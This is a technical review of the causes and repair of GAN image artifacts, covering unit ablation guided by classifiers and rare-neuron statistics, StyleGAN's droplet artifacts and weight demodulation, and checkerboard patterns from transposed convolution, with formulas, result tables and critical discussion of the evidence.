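Of the 20 units with the highest FID, 10 were among the 20 that people had flagged, whereas chance would produce less than one match. Ablating the 20 highest-FID units lowered the FID to 27.6, almost as low as ablating the manually flagged units did, and ablating all 30 units on either list lowered it to 26.1. The two lists therefore repair the images about equally well, though they share only half their units. Perhaps people overlooked some faulty units, or perhaps each defect depends on several units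 and removing any of them helps. The comparison also favours the automatic list somewhat, since FID was used both to choose its units and to measure the result.

### Training a classifier to find defects

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, first counted how often three Progressive GANs produce defective images. By their labels, 38.71 percent of the celebrity faces were defective, 16.79 percent of the churches and 40.91 percent of the bedrooms. These shares don't show which generator is best, because the criteria differed by subject. A face counted as defective if the neck was missing or the hair merged with the background, a church if it was transparent, and a bedroom if it had no bed or looked like a painting.

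The discriminator did not separate normal faces from defective ones. Its scores for the two groups overlapped, and two faces with similar faults in the background received different scores. This is not very surprising, because the discriminator learned to distinguish real images from all generated ones, good or bad.

Tousi and colleagues instead labelled 2,000 generated images by hand and trained a classifier to sort images into defective, normal and real. They used an existing network such as ResNet-18 as a fixed feature extractor and trained only one final layer. They then applied Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a given class. The heatmap for the "defective" class serves as a rough mask of the defect, so no one has to draw a mask by hand.

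With a mask available, the rest works much as it does for objects. A unit's active region consists of the positions where its activation is among the highest 0.5 percent of its values across all images. The defective score of unit $u$ in layer $l$ is the average overlap between this region and the mask:

$$DS_{l,u} = \frac{1}{|X_a|} \sum_{x \in X_a} \frac{|A_u(x) \cap L(x)|}{|A_u(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

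Here $X_a$ is the set of defective images, $A_u(x)$ is the unit's active region in image $x$, upsampled to the mask's resolution, and $L(x)$ is the mask. Bau and colleagues average the areas before dividing, which gives large objects more weight, whereas Tousi and colleagues divide for each image and then average, so a small stain counts as much as a ruined background.

They began by ablating the 20 highest-scoring units of the sixth layer. This removed a shadow that the FID method had left in place, but it did not fix a hole in a church wall or a faulty texture. The top 20 left out some of the units involved in the texture, and the texture error disappeared when they picked out 15 related units by hand and ablated those. Simply ablating more units does not solve the problem, because it damages the rest of the picture. In one church image, ablating progressively more units shrank a stain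 in the corner but also degraded the trees and the building.

#### Sequential correction

The answer that Tousi and colleagues propose is to intervene more gently in several layers. Their sequential correction starts at the first layer and takes the 20 percent of units with the highest defective scores, about 100 units in a layer of 512. It multiplies the activation of each by

$$\lambda\,(1 - DS_{l,u})$$

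where $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the scores have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit with a score of 0.8 thus keeps 18 percent of its activation, and one with a score of 0.3 keeps 63 percent. The next layer receives the corrected feature maps, and the procedure repeats up to the sixth layer. The remaining layers run as usual.

Tousi and colleagues chose the settings by experimenting on the face generator. Correcting 20 percent of the units gave the best FID. Stopping at layer 6 gave the best realism score, while continuing to layer 9 or 12 raised the FID sharply. The realism score, from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, measures how close a single image is to real images in a classifier's features.

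For the main comparison, they applied each method to the same 1,000 defective images per generator and computed the FID against 1,000 real ones. FID comes out higher with so few images, so these figures are comparable only with one another:

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, unmodified | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
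| Highest-FID units ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with highest defective scores ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, unmodified | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Sequential correction is the best repair for all three generators. It closes about 94 percent of the gap between defective and normal images for churches, 64 percent for bedrooms and only 23 percent for faces, even though the team had tuned it on faces. The older FID method made the faces worse.

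Human ratings showed a larger improvement in the faces than FID did. Raters looked at 500 repaired images per generator and relabelled 53.0 percent of the faces, 54.5 percent of the churches and 46.8 percent of the bedrooms as normal. They considered 96.0, 86.1 and 95.5 percent improved, respectively. FID may be a poor measure of face quality. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that StyleSwin, a transformer-based GAN, had the lowest FID of the high-resolution face generators in the paper's comparison but still produced many poor images. However, Tousi and colleagues report no control in which raters relabelled unrepaired images, and some borderline images would probably have changed from defective to normal on a second viewing anyway.

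The repair also removed glasses and sunglasses from some faces, turned one head to a different angle and altered the structure of a church. Such side effects are likely whenever a unit serves more than one purpose. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identified the units in the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4 that responded most to each of 40 concepts. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, up to 71 percent of the two concepts' combined units were shared. The paper concludes that zeroing these units could affect more than one concept, and fine-tunes them instead.

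Tousi and colleagues tested a local version that reduces activations only inside each image's own mask, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. They also tried this per-image correction on StyleGAN2, where a fixed list of faulty units is harder to compile because the convolution weights change from image to image. The FID of 100 defective faces fell only from 117.91 to 113.08.

### How well heatmaps locate defects

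This method depends on the Grad-CAM masks covering the actual defects. Tousi and colleagues show examples where they do, but do not compare the masks with regions marked by people.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, made such a comparison possible by having people mark the artifacts in 10,168 generated images, pixel by pixel. They applied Grad-CAM to a classifier trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. On StyleGAN2 images, the resulting heatmaps had an average IoU of 4.38 percent with the human masks, compared with 38.53 percent for a segmentation network trained on the human masks. The segmentation network reached 46.45 percent on images from StyleGAN3, a later model that was not in its training data.

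In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that covers newer generators. They collected images from 13 text-to-image models and hired 12 annotators, three of whom worked on each image in turn. The benchmark has 3,035 images with marked artifacts, ranging from warped edges to impossible reflections. They tested seven published detectors of generated images, and the IoU between the detectors' heatmaps and the human masks was between 0.4 and 9.0 percent. Artifact boundaries are often debatable, so scores near 100 percent are unrealistic, but a segmentation network trained on the masks reached 27.2 percent, which shows that the data allow much higher scores than the heatmaps achieved.

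Xiao and colleagues also trained their own detector. Its balanced accuracy was 89.3 percent, but the IoU of its heatmaps was only 8.8 percent. Apparently, a classifier can classify an image correctly for reasons that have little to do with the defects people see.

These results are a reason for caution about the defective score, but they don't refute it. The tested classifiers separate real from generated images, which they can do using faint statistical traces all over the picture. The classifier of Tousi and colleagues also has to separate defective images from normal ones by the same generator, which should make it rely more on visible faults. Averaging over many images also cancels random errors in the masks.

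It doesn't cancel systematic errors. If people with glasses are more common among the defective faces, the classifier can learn to treat glasses as a sign of a defect, and the units that draw glasses then get high scores. Tousi and colleagues suspect that undesirable features in the classifier explain the missing glasses. One could check this by recomputing the defective scores with human-made masks and seeing whether the same units score highest.

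### Rarely active neurons

Two later methods from the same research group use only the generator's activations, without labels or classifiers. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, varied the latent code in small steps along each of its axes and recorded how single neurons responded. Neurons in defective regions of an image were often active only for codes close to the current one, with a sharp peak. Images with many such neurons tended to look worse. Reducing the activations of the most affected units slightly raised the realism score for all four StyleGAN2 models tested, but lowered it for Progressive GAN's bedrooms and churches. The measurement is slow, taking about 26 seconds per StyleGAN2 image on one graphics card.

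Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, use a much simpler quantity. The activation rate of neuron $n$ in layer $i$ is the share of latent codes for which its activation $f_n^i$ is positive:

$$R_n^i = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathbf{1}\left(f_n^i(z) > 0\right)\right]$$

Choi and colleagues estimate each neuron's activation rate from 30,000 random codes. A neuron with a rate of 0.1 is active in about one image out of ten. They hypothesize that frequently active neurons build what all the images have in common, such as the general shape of a face, and that rarely active neurons add the unusual content that makes images diverse but often generate it badly.

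To test the hypothesis, they generated 50,000 images with each of six models and counted each image's active neurons with a rate of at most 0.3 in three early layers. They then compared the 2,000 images with the most such neurons to the 2,000 with the fewest. For StyleGAN2's faces, the images with few rare neurons had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.22, and those with many had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.48. The differences had the same direction in all six models. The gap in precision was larger for Progressive GAN's faces, at 0.92 for images with few rare neurons and 0.46 for those with many. Some of the difference follows from the definition, since an image that activates many rare neurons has to be unusual for its generator. However, the images with many rare neurons were also worse, which the definition does not require.

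The repair is called sequential ablation:

1. Choose a maximum rate, such as 0.3, and a set of early layers.
2. Compute the feature maps of the next layer for the given latent code.
3. If the layer is in the set, find the neurons that are active for this image and have a rate no higher than the maximum, and set them to zero.
4. Pass the result on and repeat until the image is finished.

The method works on single neurons, so it can turn a channel off at the chin and leave it on at the forehead. The set of neurons it affects also differs from image to image, because it affects only active ones.

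Choi and colleagues labelled 10,000 of StyleGAN2's faces by hand, found 1,300 of them defective and tried various settings on those. The unmodified images had an FID of 48.9 against 10,000 real photographs. After ablation the FID was as follows:

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layers 0, 1 | Layers 0, 1, 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at most 0.7 | 240.8 | 241.2 | 259.0 | 233.3 | 277.7 | 342.5 |
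| Rate at most 0.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| Rate at most 0.3 | 44.9 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 35.6 | **29.6** | 39.2 |
| Rate at most 0.1 | 48.7 | 46.9 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| Rate above 0.7 | 74.1 | 124.1 | 118.6 | 147.2 | 155.1 | 163.0 |
| Random 30 percent of active neurons | 43.5 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 52.4 | 178.0 | 226.7 |

The best setting, a maximum rate of 0.3 in layers 0, 1 and 3, lowers the FID to 29.6. Several other settings come within about two points, and Choi and colleagues chose the best one using the same images they report results on, so the exact setting means little. The general pattern is more convincing. Removing rare neurons from layers 0, 1 and 3 together helps a great deal, while removing a random 30 percent of the active neurons ruins the images.

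The evidence is weaker for the other half of the hypothesis, that frequently active neurons build the essential parts of a face. Choi and colleagues take the high FIDs after removing neurons with rates above 0.7 as a sign of this. Yet for every choice of layers, removing the neurons with rates up to 0.7 gave an even higher FID. In layer 0, it was 240.8, compared with 74.1 for the neurons above 0.7. The two tests probably removed different numbers of neurons, and the number may matter as much as the rate.

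Randomly ablating neurons in layer 0 lowers the FID from 48.9 to 43.5, slightly more than removing the rare neurons there does. When all the test images are defective to begin with, a moderate disturbance can improve them on average by replacing a bad picture with a more ordinary one. Random ablation always made things worse in the experiments of Tousi and colleagues, but the layer 0 result shows why a drop in FID alone is weak evidence for having found the right neurons.

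### Repair at the cost of variety

There is an older and simpler way to get better pictures out of a StyleGAN. The truncation trick moves the second latent code $w$, which sets the styles, towards its average $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 gives every image the same average style. Users often choose 0.7. Truncation requires no search for faulty units, but it makes the images more alike. In examples from *Feature Proliferation* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2023), truncation removes a man's glasses along with the artifact.

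Switching off rare neurons can have much the same effect. When Choi and colleagues raised the maximum rate to 0.5, some faces kept only their basic features. When they extended the ablation to layers 5 and 7, in their example most of the background disappeared and the hairstyle changed. They measured precision and recall for images with many and few rare neurons, but not before and after the repair, so it isn't known how much the best setting reduces variety.

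Their labelling rule suggests that ablation also suppresses objects that belong in portraits. A face counted as defective if part of it was distorted, or if the image contained a strange object resembling a hat, a hand or a microphone, all of which appear in real portraits. Zhang and colleagues found that the artifacts in StyleGAN2's faces are concentrated around and below the chin, where the generator often produces badly drawn microphones, necklaces and clothing. Ablation removes the bad microphone without replacing it with a good one, so the image looks better but the generator produces even fewer microphones than before. The method also removed watermarks from images of cats and churches. Few users will miss them, but if the training photographs had watermarks, the generator was imitating its data correctly.

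Some methods reduce recall less than truncation does. Jeong and colleagues compared truncated images with untruncated images selected for having few sharply peaked neurons. The selected images had much higher recall for StyleGAN2, but for Progressive GAN the truncated images had higher recall and lower precision.

Song and colleagues rescale individual feature maps instead of the latent code. They estimate each map's typical average value from about 3,000 images, then look for maps whose average in a given image is more than two standard deviations from it. They divide each of these maps by twice the number of standard deviations, so a map that is three away shrinks to a sixth. Like truncation, this pulls the image towards the average, but it changes only the maps that stray furthest. On StyleGAN2's faces, rescaling had an FID of 11.91, compared with 12.56 for truncation. It also kept the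 repaired images closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.24 instead of 0.31. For cats, the FIDs were 4.47 for rescaling and 7.43 for truncation. This comparison doesn't include an FID for the unmodified generator, so it doesn't show whether either method improves on it. A separate comparison of precision and recall does include the unmodified StyleGAN2, and in it rescaling loses less recall than truncation for the same precision.

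### From a repair to a cause

All these studies conclude that certain units or neurons cause artifacts. This is true in the narrow sense that removing their activations often removes the defect. It is harder to say how much of the measured improvement comes from those particular units. All the researchers except Song and colleagues measured their repairs on images selected for being defective or for activating the suspect units or neurons.

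In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues selected images in which the 20 artifact units were highly active. Setting those units to zero changes the feature maps a lot, while setting 20 random units to zero probably changes them less, so the two conditions differ in the size of the change as well as in the choice of units. A fairer control would take 20 unflagged units, collect the images that activate them most, and zero them in those images. If FID fell there too, part of the original gain came from making extreme images more ordinary. The crowd workers' preference is harder to explain this way, since they judged whether each picture looked realistic.

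Song and colleagues tested whether they could create an artifact as well as remove one. In one defective StyleGAN2 image, they traced an artifact to a third-layer feature map with abnormally large values, whose pattern spread to more and more maps in later layers. Setting the map to zero reduced the spread and the artifact. Inserting the abnormal features into a good image produced a similar spread and artifact. The two results are better evidence that the features cause the artifact than ablation alone, because ablation might work just by making images more ordinary, which would not explain why inserting the features creates the defect. However, they demonstrate this on individual examples and give no success rate.

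Song and colleagues attribute the faulty activations that emerged in training to the way StyleGAN2 keeps its activations at a standard size, which relies on an assumption about the incoming feature maps instead of measuring them. They saw no significant spread in the original StyleGAN, which measures them. This fits their explanation, but the two models also differ in other ways, and the team did not retrain a network to isolate the effect of this difference.

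Jeong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the generator's training updates. In a simplified linear version of the original GAN, one update changes the activation $h_i$ of a neuron to

$$h_i + \delta_i \lVert h_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

where $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the vector of activations in the previous layer. The factor $\delta_i$ is positive if raising the neuron's activation makes the discriminator more likely to accept the image, and negative if it makes rejection more likely. A neuron that is active and draws something unconvincing therefore becomes a little less active for that latent code. If this happens for many codes, the region of latent space where the neuron is active shrinks. Should training end before the region is gone, a few codes still activate the neuron and produce the artifact. Jeong and colleagues call this a partial explanation and leave the theory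 as an open question.

On this account, the faulty neurons are leftovers that training has not finished suppressing, whereas Choi and colleagues see them as failed attempts at rare content. Both explanations could be true of the same badly drawn microphone. To test the first, one could train the generator for longer and check whether the defect becomes rarer. To test the second, one could train it on more portraits with microphones and check whether it starts to draw microphones properly.

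## Droplet artifacts in StyleGAN and the normalization behind them

Ablating faulty units does not change the design that produced them. Researchers traced one defect of the original StyleGAN to a part of its design and replaced that part.

Most StyleGAN images contain a shiny blob that looks like a drop of water. The 2019 online guide *Learn to spot fake faces at a glance*, from Which Face Is Real?, compares these blobs to water splotches on old photographic prints. The blobs can appear anywhere but are common where the hair meets the background.

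Many finished images show no obvious blob. Even for these, Karras and colleagues found a small, very strong spot in every feature map from a resolution of 64 by 64 upward, as they reported in their StyleGAN2 paper. The spot grew stronger at each higher resolution. This puzzled them, because the discriminator should be able to detect such a consistent flaw, and training should then remove it.

### Adaptive instance normalization

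They traced the problem to adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), the step in which StyleGAN normalizes, scales and shifts each feature map $x_i$:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_i)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map over all its positions in the current image. The style $y$ supplies the scale $y_{s,i}$ and the shift $y_{b,i}$. Karras and colleagues explained when they introduced StyleGAN that the division removes the statistics set by the previous style. Each style therefore controls only one convolution, which helps keep coarse and fine features separate.

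The division also removes the differences in strength between maps. If a convolution produces a strong map for hair, with a standard deviation of 10, and a faint one for an earring, with a standard deviation of 0.1, both have a standard deviation of 1 after normalization, so the faint map becomes as strong as the other. The style can then make one map stronger again, but its scales come from the latent code, not from the convolution's output.

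Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found an early hint that instance normalization did harm. When they compared several variants of StyleGAN, switching it off "unexpectedly" improved recall. That variant also had the best FID of those they tested. They left the explanation for future work.

### A spike that rescales the rest of the map

Karras and colleagues propose that the droplet is a way around the normalization, with the generator "intentionally sneaking signal strength information past instance normalization". They use "intentionally" to mean that training favoured weights that produce spikes because the spikes made the images better overall.

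The arithmetic is simple. Take a feature map of 32 by 32, or 1,024 positions, where 4 positions have the value 100 and the other 1,020 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean of the whole map is about 0.4, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{4 \cdot 100^2 + 1020 \cdot 1}{1024} - 0.4^2} \approx 6.3$$

Normalization divides everything by 6.3, so the content outside the spike shrinks about sixfold. With a spike of 50 the divisor would be 3.3, and with a spike of 200 it would be 12.5. A generator that can adjust the height of the spike can therefore control how strong the rest of the map is, which normalization would otherwise prevent.

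The droplets disappeared completely when Karras and colleagues removed the normalization step, which is good evidence that normalization causes them. It doesn't show that they exist to carry information about signal strength, since any explanation in which the droplets depend on normalization predicts the same result.

### Weight demodulation

A style may amplify some feature maps tenfold or more, and later layers can't handle such a signal unless something counteracts the amplification. Without the normalization, users could no longer combine the coarse styles of one image with the fine styles of another. Karras and colleagues wanted to keep this control, so they replaced the normalization with a step they call weight demodulation.

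In the revised generator, the style scales the feature maps that enter a convolution. Multiplying an incoming map by a number has the same effect as multiplying the weights that the convolution applies to it:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

Here $w_{ijk}$ is the weight that connects incoming map $i$ to outgoing map $j$ at position $k$ of the 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and $s_i$ is the style's scale for the incoming map. If the incoming activations are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the outgoing map is

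$$\sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i,k} {w'_{ijk}}^2}$$

Demodulation divides the weights by this expected value, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} {w'_{ijk}}^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Suppose an outgoing map has a weight of 1.2 for incoming map A and 5 for incoming map B. A style that amplifies A tenfold and leaves B unchanged turns these weights into 12 and 5. The outgoing map's expected standard deviation is then $\sqrt{12^2 + 5^2} = 13$, and dividing both weights by 13 gives final weights of about 0.92 and 0.38. A is still the dominant input after the division, and the outgoing map has an expected standard deviation of 1.

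The divisor of 13 depends only on the weights and the style, so a spike of 100 in map A doesn't change it or the strength of the rest of the map. If map A is faint in a particular image, its contribution stays faint. The layer now preserves relative strength with or without a spike.

Karras and colleagues acknowledge that demodulation is a weaker form of normalization because it doesn't measure the feature maps. Song and colleagues blamed this weakness for StyleGAN2's artifacts.

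The new generator produced no droplets, either in its images or in its feature maps. The scores changed much less:

| Training images | Normalization | FID | Precision | Recall | Perceptual path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Adaptive instance normalization | 4.40 | 0.721 | 0.399 | 212.1 |
| Faces | Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 0.702 | 0.425 | 175.4 |
| Cars | Adaptive instance normalization | 3.27 | 0.701 | 0.435 | 1,484.5 |
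| Cars | Weight demodulation | 3.04 | 0.685 | 0.488 | 862.4 |

The repair removed a defect visible in most of the faces, but FID moved by only 0.01. FID is evidently insensitive to droplets, so anyone judging the repair by this score would have concluded that it had no effect. Recall rose and precision fell for both faces and cars. Karras and colleagues consider this a good trade, because users can turn recall into precision with the truncation trick but can't do the reverse.

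The generator with demodulation also differs from the old one in smaller ways. For example, it adds the noise outside the part of the layer that the style controls, and it no longer normalizes the mean. Karras and colleagues report that these changes were neutral or slightly helpful by themselves, but they may account for some of the differences in the table. The other changes that turned StyleGAN into StyleGAN2, including a path length regularizer, larger networks and the removal of progressive growing, came later and don't affect the comparison.

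### The noise-based account

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, agree that normalization is involved but don't think the blobs serve a purpose. They argue that random noise starts a spike, later layers spread it, and normalization amplifies it.

Tan and colleagues argue that training concentrates on the face and leaves the background loosely controlled, so the noise that StyleGAN adds at each layer makes the background of the feature maps vary at random. With up to 512 channels per layer, a strong spot will almost certainly appear by chance in the background of some map. To check this, they ran the generator several times on the same latent code with different noise. The face hardly changed, but the blob appeared in a different place each time.

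They used the tools from *GAN Dissection* to study how the spike spread in a StyleGAN that they had trained without noise to avoid interference. When they ablated the unit in the 8-by-8 layer that was most active where the blob appeared, the blob moved. It moved again when they ablated the unit that was most active at the new location, but further ablations hardly shifted it, and it never disappeared entirely. In many images the same unit determined the blob's position, and that unit had an unusually large scale and shift in its AdaIN step.

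In the 128 by 128 layer, ablating one unit at a time changed only the blob's colour or texture. Its position stayed the same even when Tan and colleagues ablated every unit in the layer except one. So a few early units determine the blob's position, and by the middle of the network it appears in almost every unit. By contrast, switching off 20 tree units in Progressive GAN removed about half the trees.

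#### How much normalization amplifies a spike

For the last step, Tan and colleagues calculate what normalization does to a small strong region. Let a share $a$ of the positions have the high mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and let the rest have the low mean $\mu_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$. The whole map then has the mean and variance

$$\mu = a\mu_1 + (1-a)\mu_2$$

$$\sigma^2 = a\sigma_1^2 + (1-a)\sigma_2^2 + a(1-a)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$$

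If $\mu_1$ is much larger than $\mu_2$, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the average value of the strong region after normalization is

$$\frac{\mu_1 - \mu}{\sigma} \approx \frac{(1-a)\,\mu_1}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,\mu_1^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}$$

The original height $\mu_1$ cancels out, so the result depends only on the size of the region. For a region of 4 positions out of 1,024, $a$ is 1/256 and the result is about 16. This size is realistic, since the artifacts that Tan and colleagues saw in 32-by-32 maps covered three or four pixels. For a facial feature that covers a tenth of the map, the result is only 3.

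"Amplification" is a slightly misleading word for this, because normalization divides every value in a map by the same number. A spike doesn't grow relative to its surroundings, and a spike of 100 falls to 16. But normalization does change the balance between maps, which the next convolution adds together. A map with a tiny spike can contribute 16 at one position, while a map with a broad feature contributes 3. A faint spot in an otherwise nearly empty map also rises to about 16, so a chance irregularity can grow from layer to layer.

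Tan and colleagues also use this calculation to explain why an image rarely has more than one blob. A region must be small for normalization to amplify it, but if it is too small, the convolutions don't spread it to other maps. They attribute the blob's round shape to the 3-by-3 convolutions, because positions in the middle of a strong region have more strong neighbours than those at its edge.

#### Pixel-instance normalization

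Progressive GAN, from which StyleGAN developed, didn't have a serious problem with such blobs. Tan and colleagues therefore undid StyleGAN's changes one at a time and retrained the network. The blobs remained when they removed the noise, the blurring, the style step or the network that computes the second code, and when they fed the latent code into the first layer as Progressive GAN does. They disappeared only when Progressive GAN's pixelwise normalization replaced instance normalization:

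$$y^P_{chw} = \frac{x_{chw}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} x_{ihw}^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $x_{chw}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(h, w)$, and $C$ is the number of channels. If all the channels have a value of 100 at one position, normalization changes them all to 1, and the large values don't affect the other positions.

The faces without blobs were of lower quality, so Tan and colleagues combined the two kinds of normalization in what they call pixel-instance normalization:

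$$y = \rho \cdot y^P + (1-\rho) \cdot y^I$$

Here $y^I$ is the result of instance normalization, and $\rho$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each channel. Training starts from $\rho = 0$, which is the original StyleGAN. After training, the early layers mostly used instance normalization and the later layers mostly pixelwise normalization. The sample images have no blobs and look better than those made with pixelwise normalization alone. Tan and colleagues don't report FID or recall for this repair, so we can't compare it with demodulation.

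### Does the droplet have a function?

Much of this evidence fits both accounts. Both predict that spikes appear in many feature maps and disappear under demodulation or pixelwise normalization, because with either method a spike neither shrinks the rest of its map nor comes out at 16 just because it is small. The blob's movement doesn't settle which account is right either. Tan and colleagues explain that the blob moves when noise or ablation makes a different spot the strongest. But if the spike serves to control the strength of the rest of the map, it can be anywhere in the map, so noise could determine its position without causing it.

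Noise can't be the root cause, though, because blobs also appeared when Tan and colleagues retrained models without it. This result contradicts their claim that the random noise triggers the artifacts and the learned generator doesn't. The early unit that controlled the blob in many images also contradicts that claim, since its large scale and shift are learned values. The rest of their account could still hold if some other irregularity starts the spike when there is no noise.

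That explanation would still have trouble accounting for why training leaves such a conspicuous flaw in place. The discriminator penalizes the droplets, and the generator could respond by learning smaller values for the units that start the spike. It makes more sense that the droplets persist if they have a benefit that outweighs the penalty.

The best evidence that the droplet serves a function comes from the rare images without one, which Karras and colleagues estimate at perhaps 0.1 percent of images. These images are severely corrupted. In the example they show, the maps look normal at 64 by 64, but the droplet fails to form at 128 by 128. The facial features are then too strong after normalization, the signal overshoots at 256 by 256, and several spurious droplets appear at higher resolutions. This would be expected if the later layers depend on the spike to scale down the rest of the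 map.

Karras and colleagues conclude that the generator "fully relies" on the droplet. That is plausible, but the dependence could have developed after the spikes appeared. If spikes first arose by accident and were then present in nearly every image, the later layers would have adapted to maps shrunk by a spike and would fail without one. In a ruined image, the missing droplet might also be a symptom of an earlier fault that caused the damage by itself. To test this, one could overwrite the spike in a good image with ordinary background values, then repeat the edit while dividing the normalized map by the factor that the spike would have produced. If the first change ruins the image and the second leaves it intact, the later layers need the rescaling and nothing else from the spike.

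*Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a result that fits less well with the idea that the droplets serve a function. Its GAN, which turns cat faces into human faces, produced water-drop artifacts. When the researchers kept instance normalization but limited the AdaIN scale and shift to values between 0 and 1, the drops disappeared and FID improved from 78.92 to 72.53. Normalization still erases relative strength in this design, so the generator should still benefit from spikes. Limiting the scale does restrict how large a spike can grow, which would help if the amplification account is right. But this network works from an input photograph, and the only evidence that the drops disappeared is example images, so the result is weak evidence against the StyleGAN findings.

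The evidence that instance normalization causes the droplets is very strong, since two teams retrained StyleGAN with different replacements for it and both got rid of them. The volume-control account better explains why the droplets persist, although nobody has shown that the spike's height carries useful information from one layer to the next.

### Normalization and spikes in later networks

Later GANs kept some of these changes and reversed others. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, kept StyleGAN2's modulated convolutions but dropped the noise inputs, with little effect on FID. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) removed demodulation, noise and every normalization layer, and used suitably small initial weights to keep the signal from growing out of control. Its FID on 256 by 256 pixel faces was 2.75, compared with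 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The paper also changed the loss and most of the architecture, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of normalization, but it shows that a good GAN can do without it. The transformer GANs of Hyun and colleagues again use adaptive normalization controlled by a style vector.

Similar spikes occur in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. In many of these models, a few tokens, mostly in plain background areas, have far larger values than the rest. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of the image model OpenCLIP appear to create these spikes. The researchers could move the spikes to any patch by editing the activations of such neurons. Setting the neurons to zero reduced image classification accuracy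 by about 20 percent, but moving the spikes to an extra blank token outside the image left accuracy unchanged. Like the droplet, these spikes can move but seem to be needed somewhere. They may serve a different purpose, since they appear to store information about the whole image. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found the spikes in small models as well as large ones, so model size alone doesn't explain them.

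A closer parallel to the volume control comes from language models. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that extreme activations work together with normalization to rescale everything else. When they replaced a model's normalization layers with a function that treats each number separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but the model performed clearly worse. When they kept the normalization and capped activations at 100, training diverged. Adding a learned gate after each normalization layer, which let a model rescale its signal directly, reduced the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved performance.

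The same experiment would be a good test of what causes StyleGAN's droplets. One could keep instance normalization but pass each map's original standard deviation to the next layer as an extra input. If the droplets exist to carry signal strength, they should fade once the generator has another way to transmit it. If normalization just amplifies chance irregularities, they should remain.

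## Checkerboard patterns and wrong frequencies from upsampling

A generator has to turn a small grid into a large one, and some ways of doing this leave a regular pattern in the image. Up close, many generated pictures from around 2016 have a fine checkerboard texture, strongest in bright colours. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced this texture to a single operation by working out what the operation does to its input, without having to label or ablate any units.

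### Transposed convolution

The operation is transposed convolution, also called deconvolution. It multiplies each input number by a small set of weights, the kernel, and adds the products to a neighbourhood of outputs, whereas an ordinary convolution computes each output number from a neighbourhood of inputs. Odena and colleagues compare transposed convolution to painting a square in the large image for every point in the small one. The stride is the distance between the centres of neighbouring squares, and a stride of 2 doubles the grid's height and width.

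In one dimension, take a kernel with three weights and a stride of 2. The input $a_j$ contributes to outputs $2j$, $2j+1$ and $2j+2$, and the next input starts at $2j+2$, so the two overlap at one position:

$$y_{2j} = w_0\,a_j + w_2\,a_{j-1} \qquad y_{2j+1} = w_1\,a_j$$

Away from the ends, the outputs alternate between receiving two contributions and one. If all the weights are 1, the flat input 5, 5, 5 becomes the striped output 5, 5, 10, 5, 10, 5, 5. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so each pixel receives one, two or four contributions, and the stripes become a checkerboard.

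With a kernel of four weights and a stride of 2, every output away from the ends receives two contributions. The overlap is even whenever the kernel size is a multiple of the stride, but the output can still be uneven because the weights can differ. A flat input stays flat only if $w_0 + w_2 = w_1 + w_3$. For example, the weights 3, 1, 1, 1 turn a flat input of 5 into alternating values of 20 and 10.

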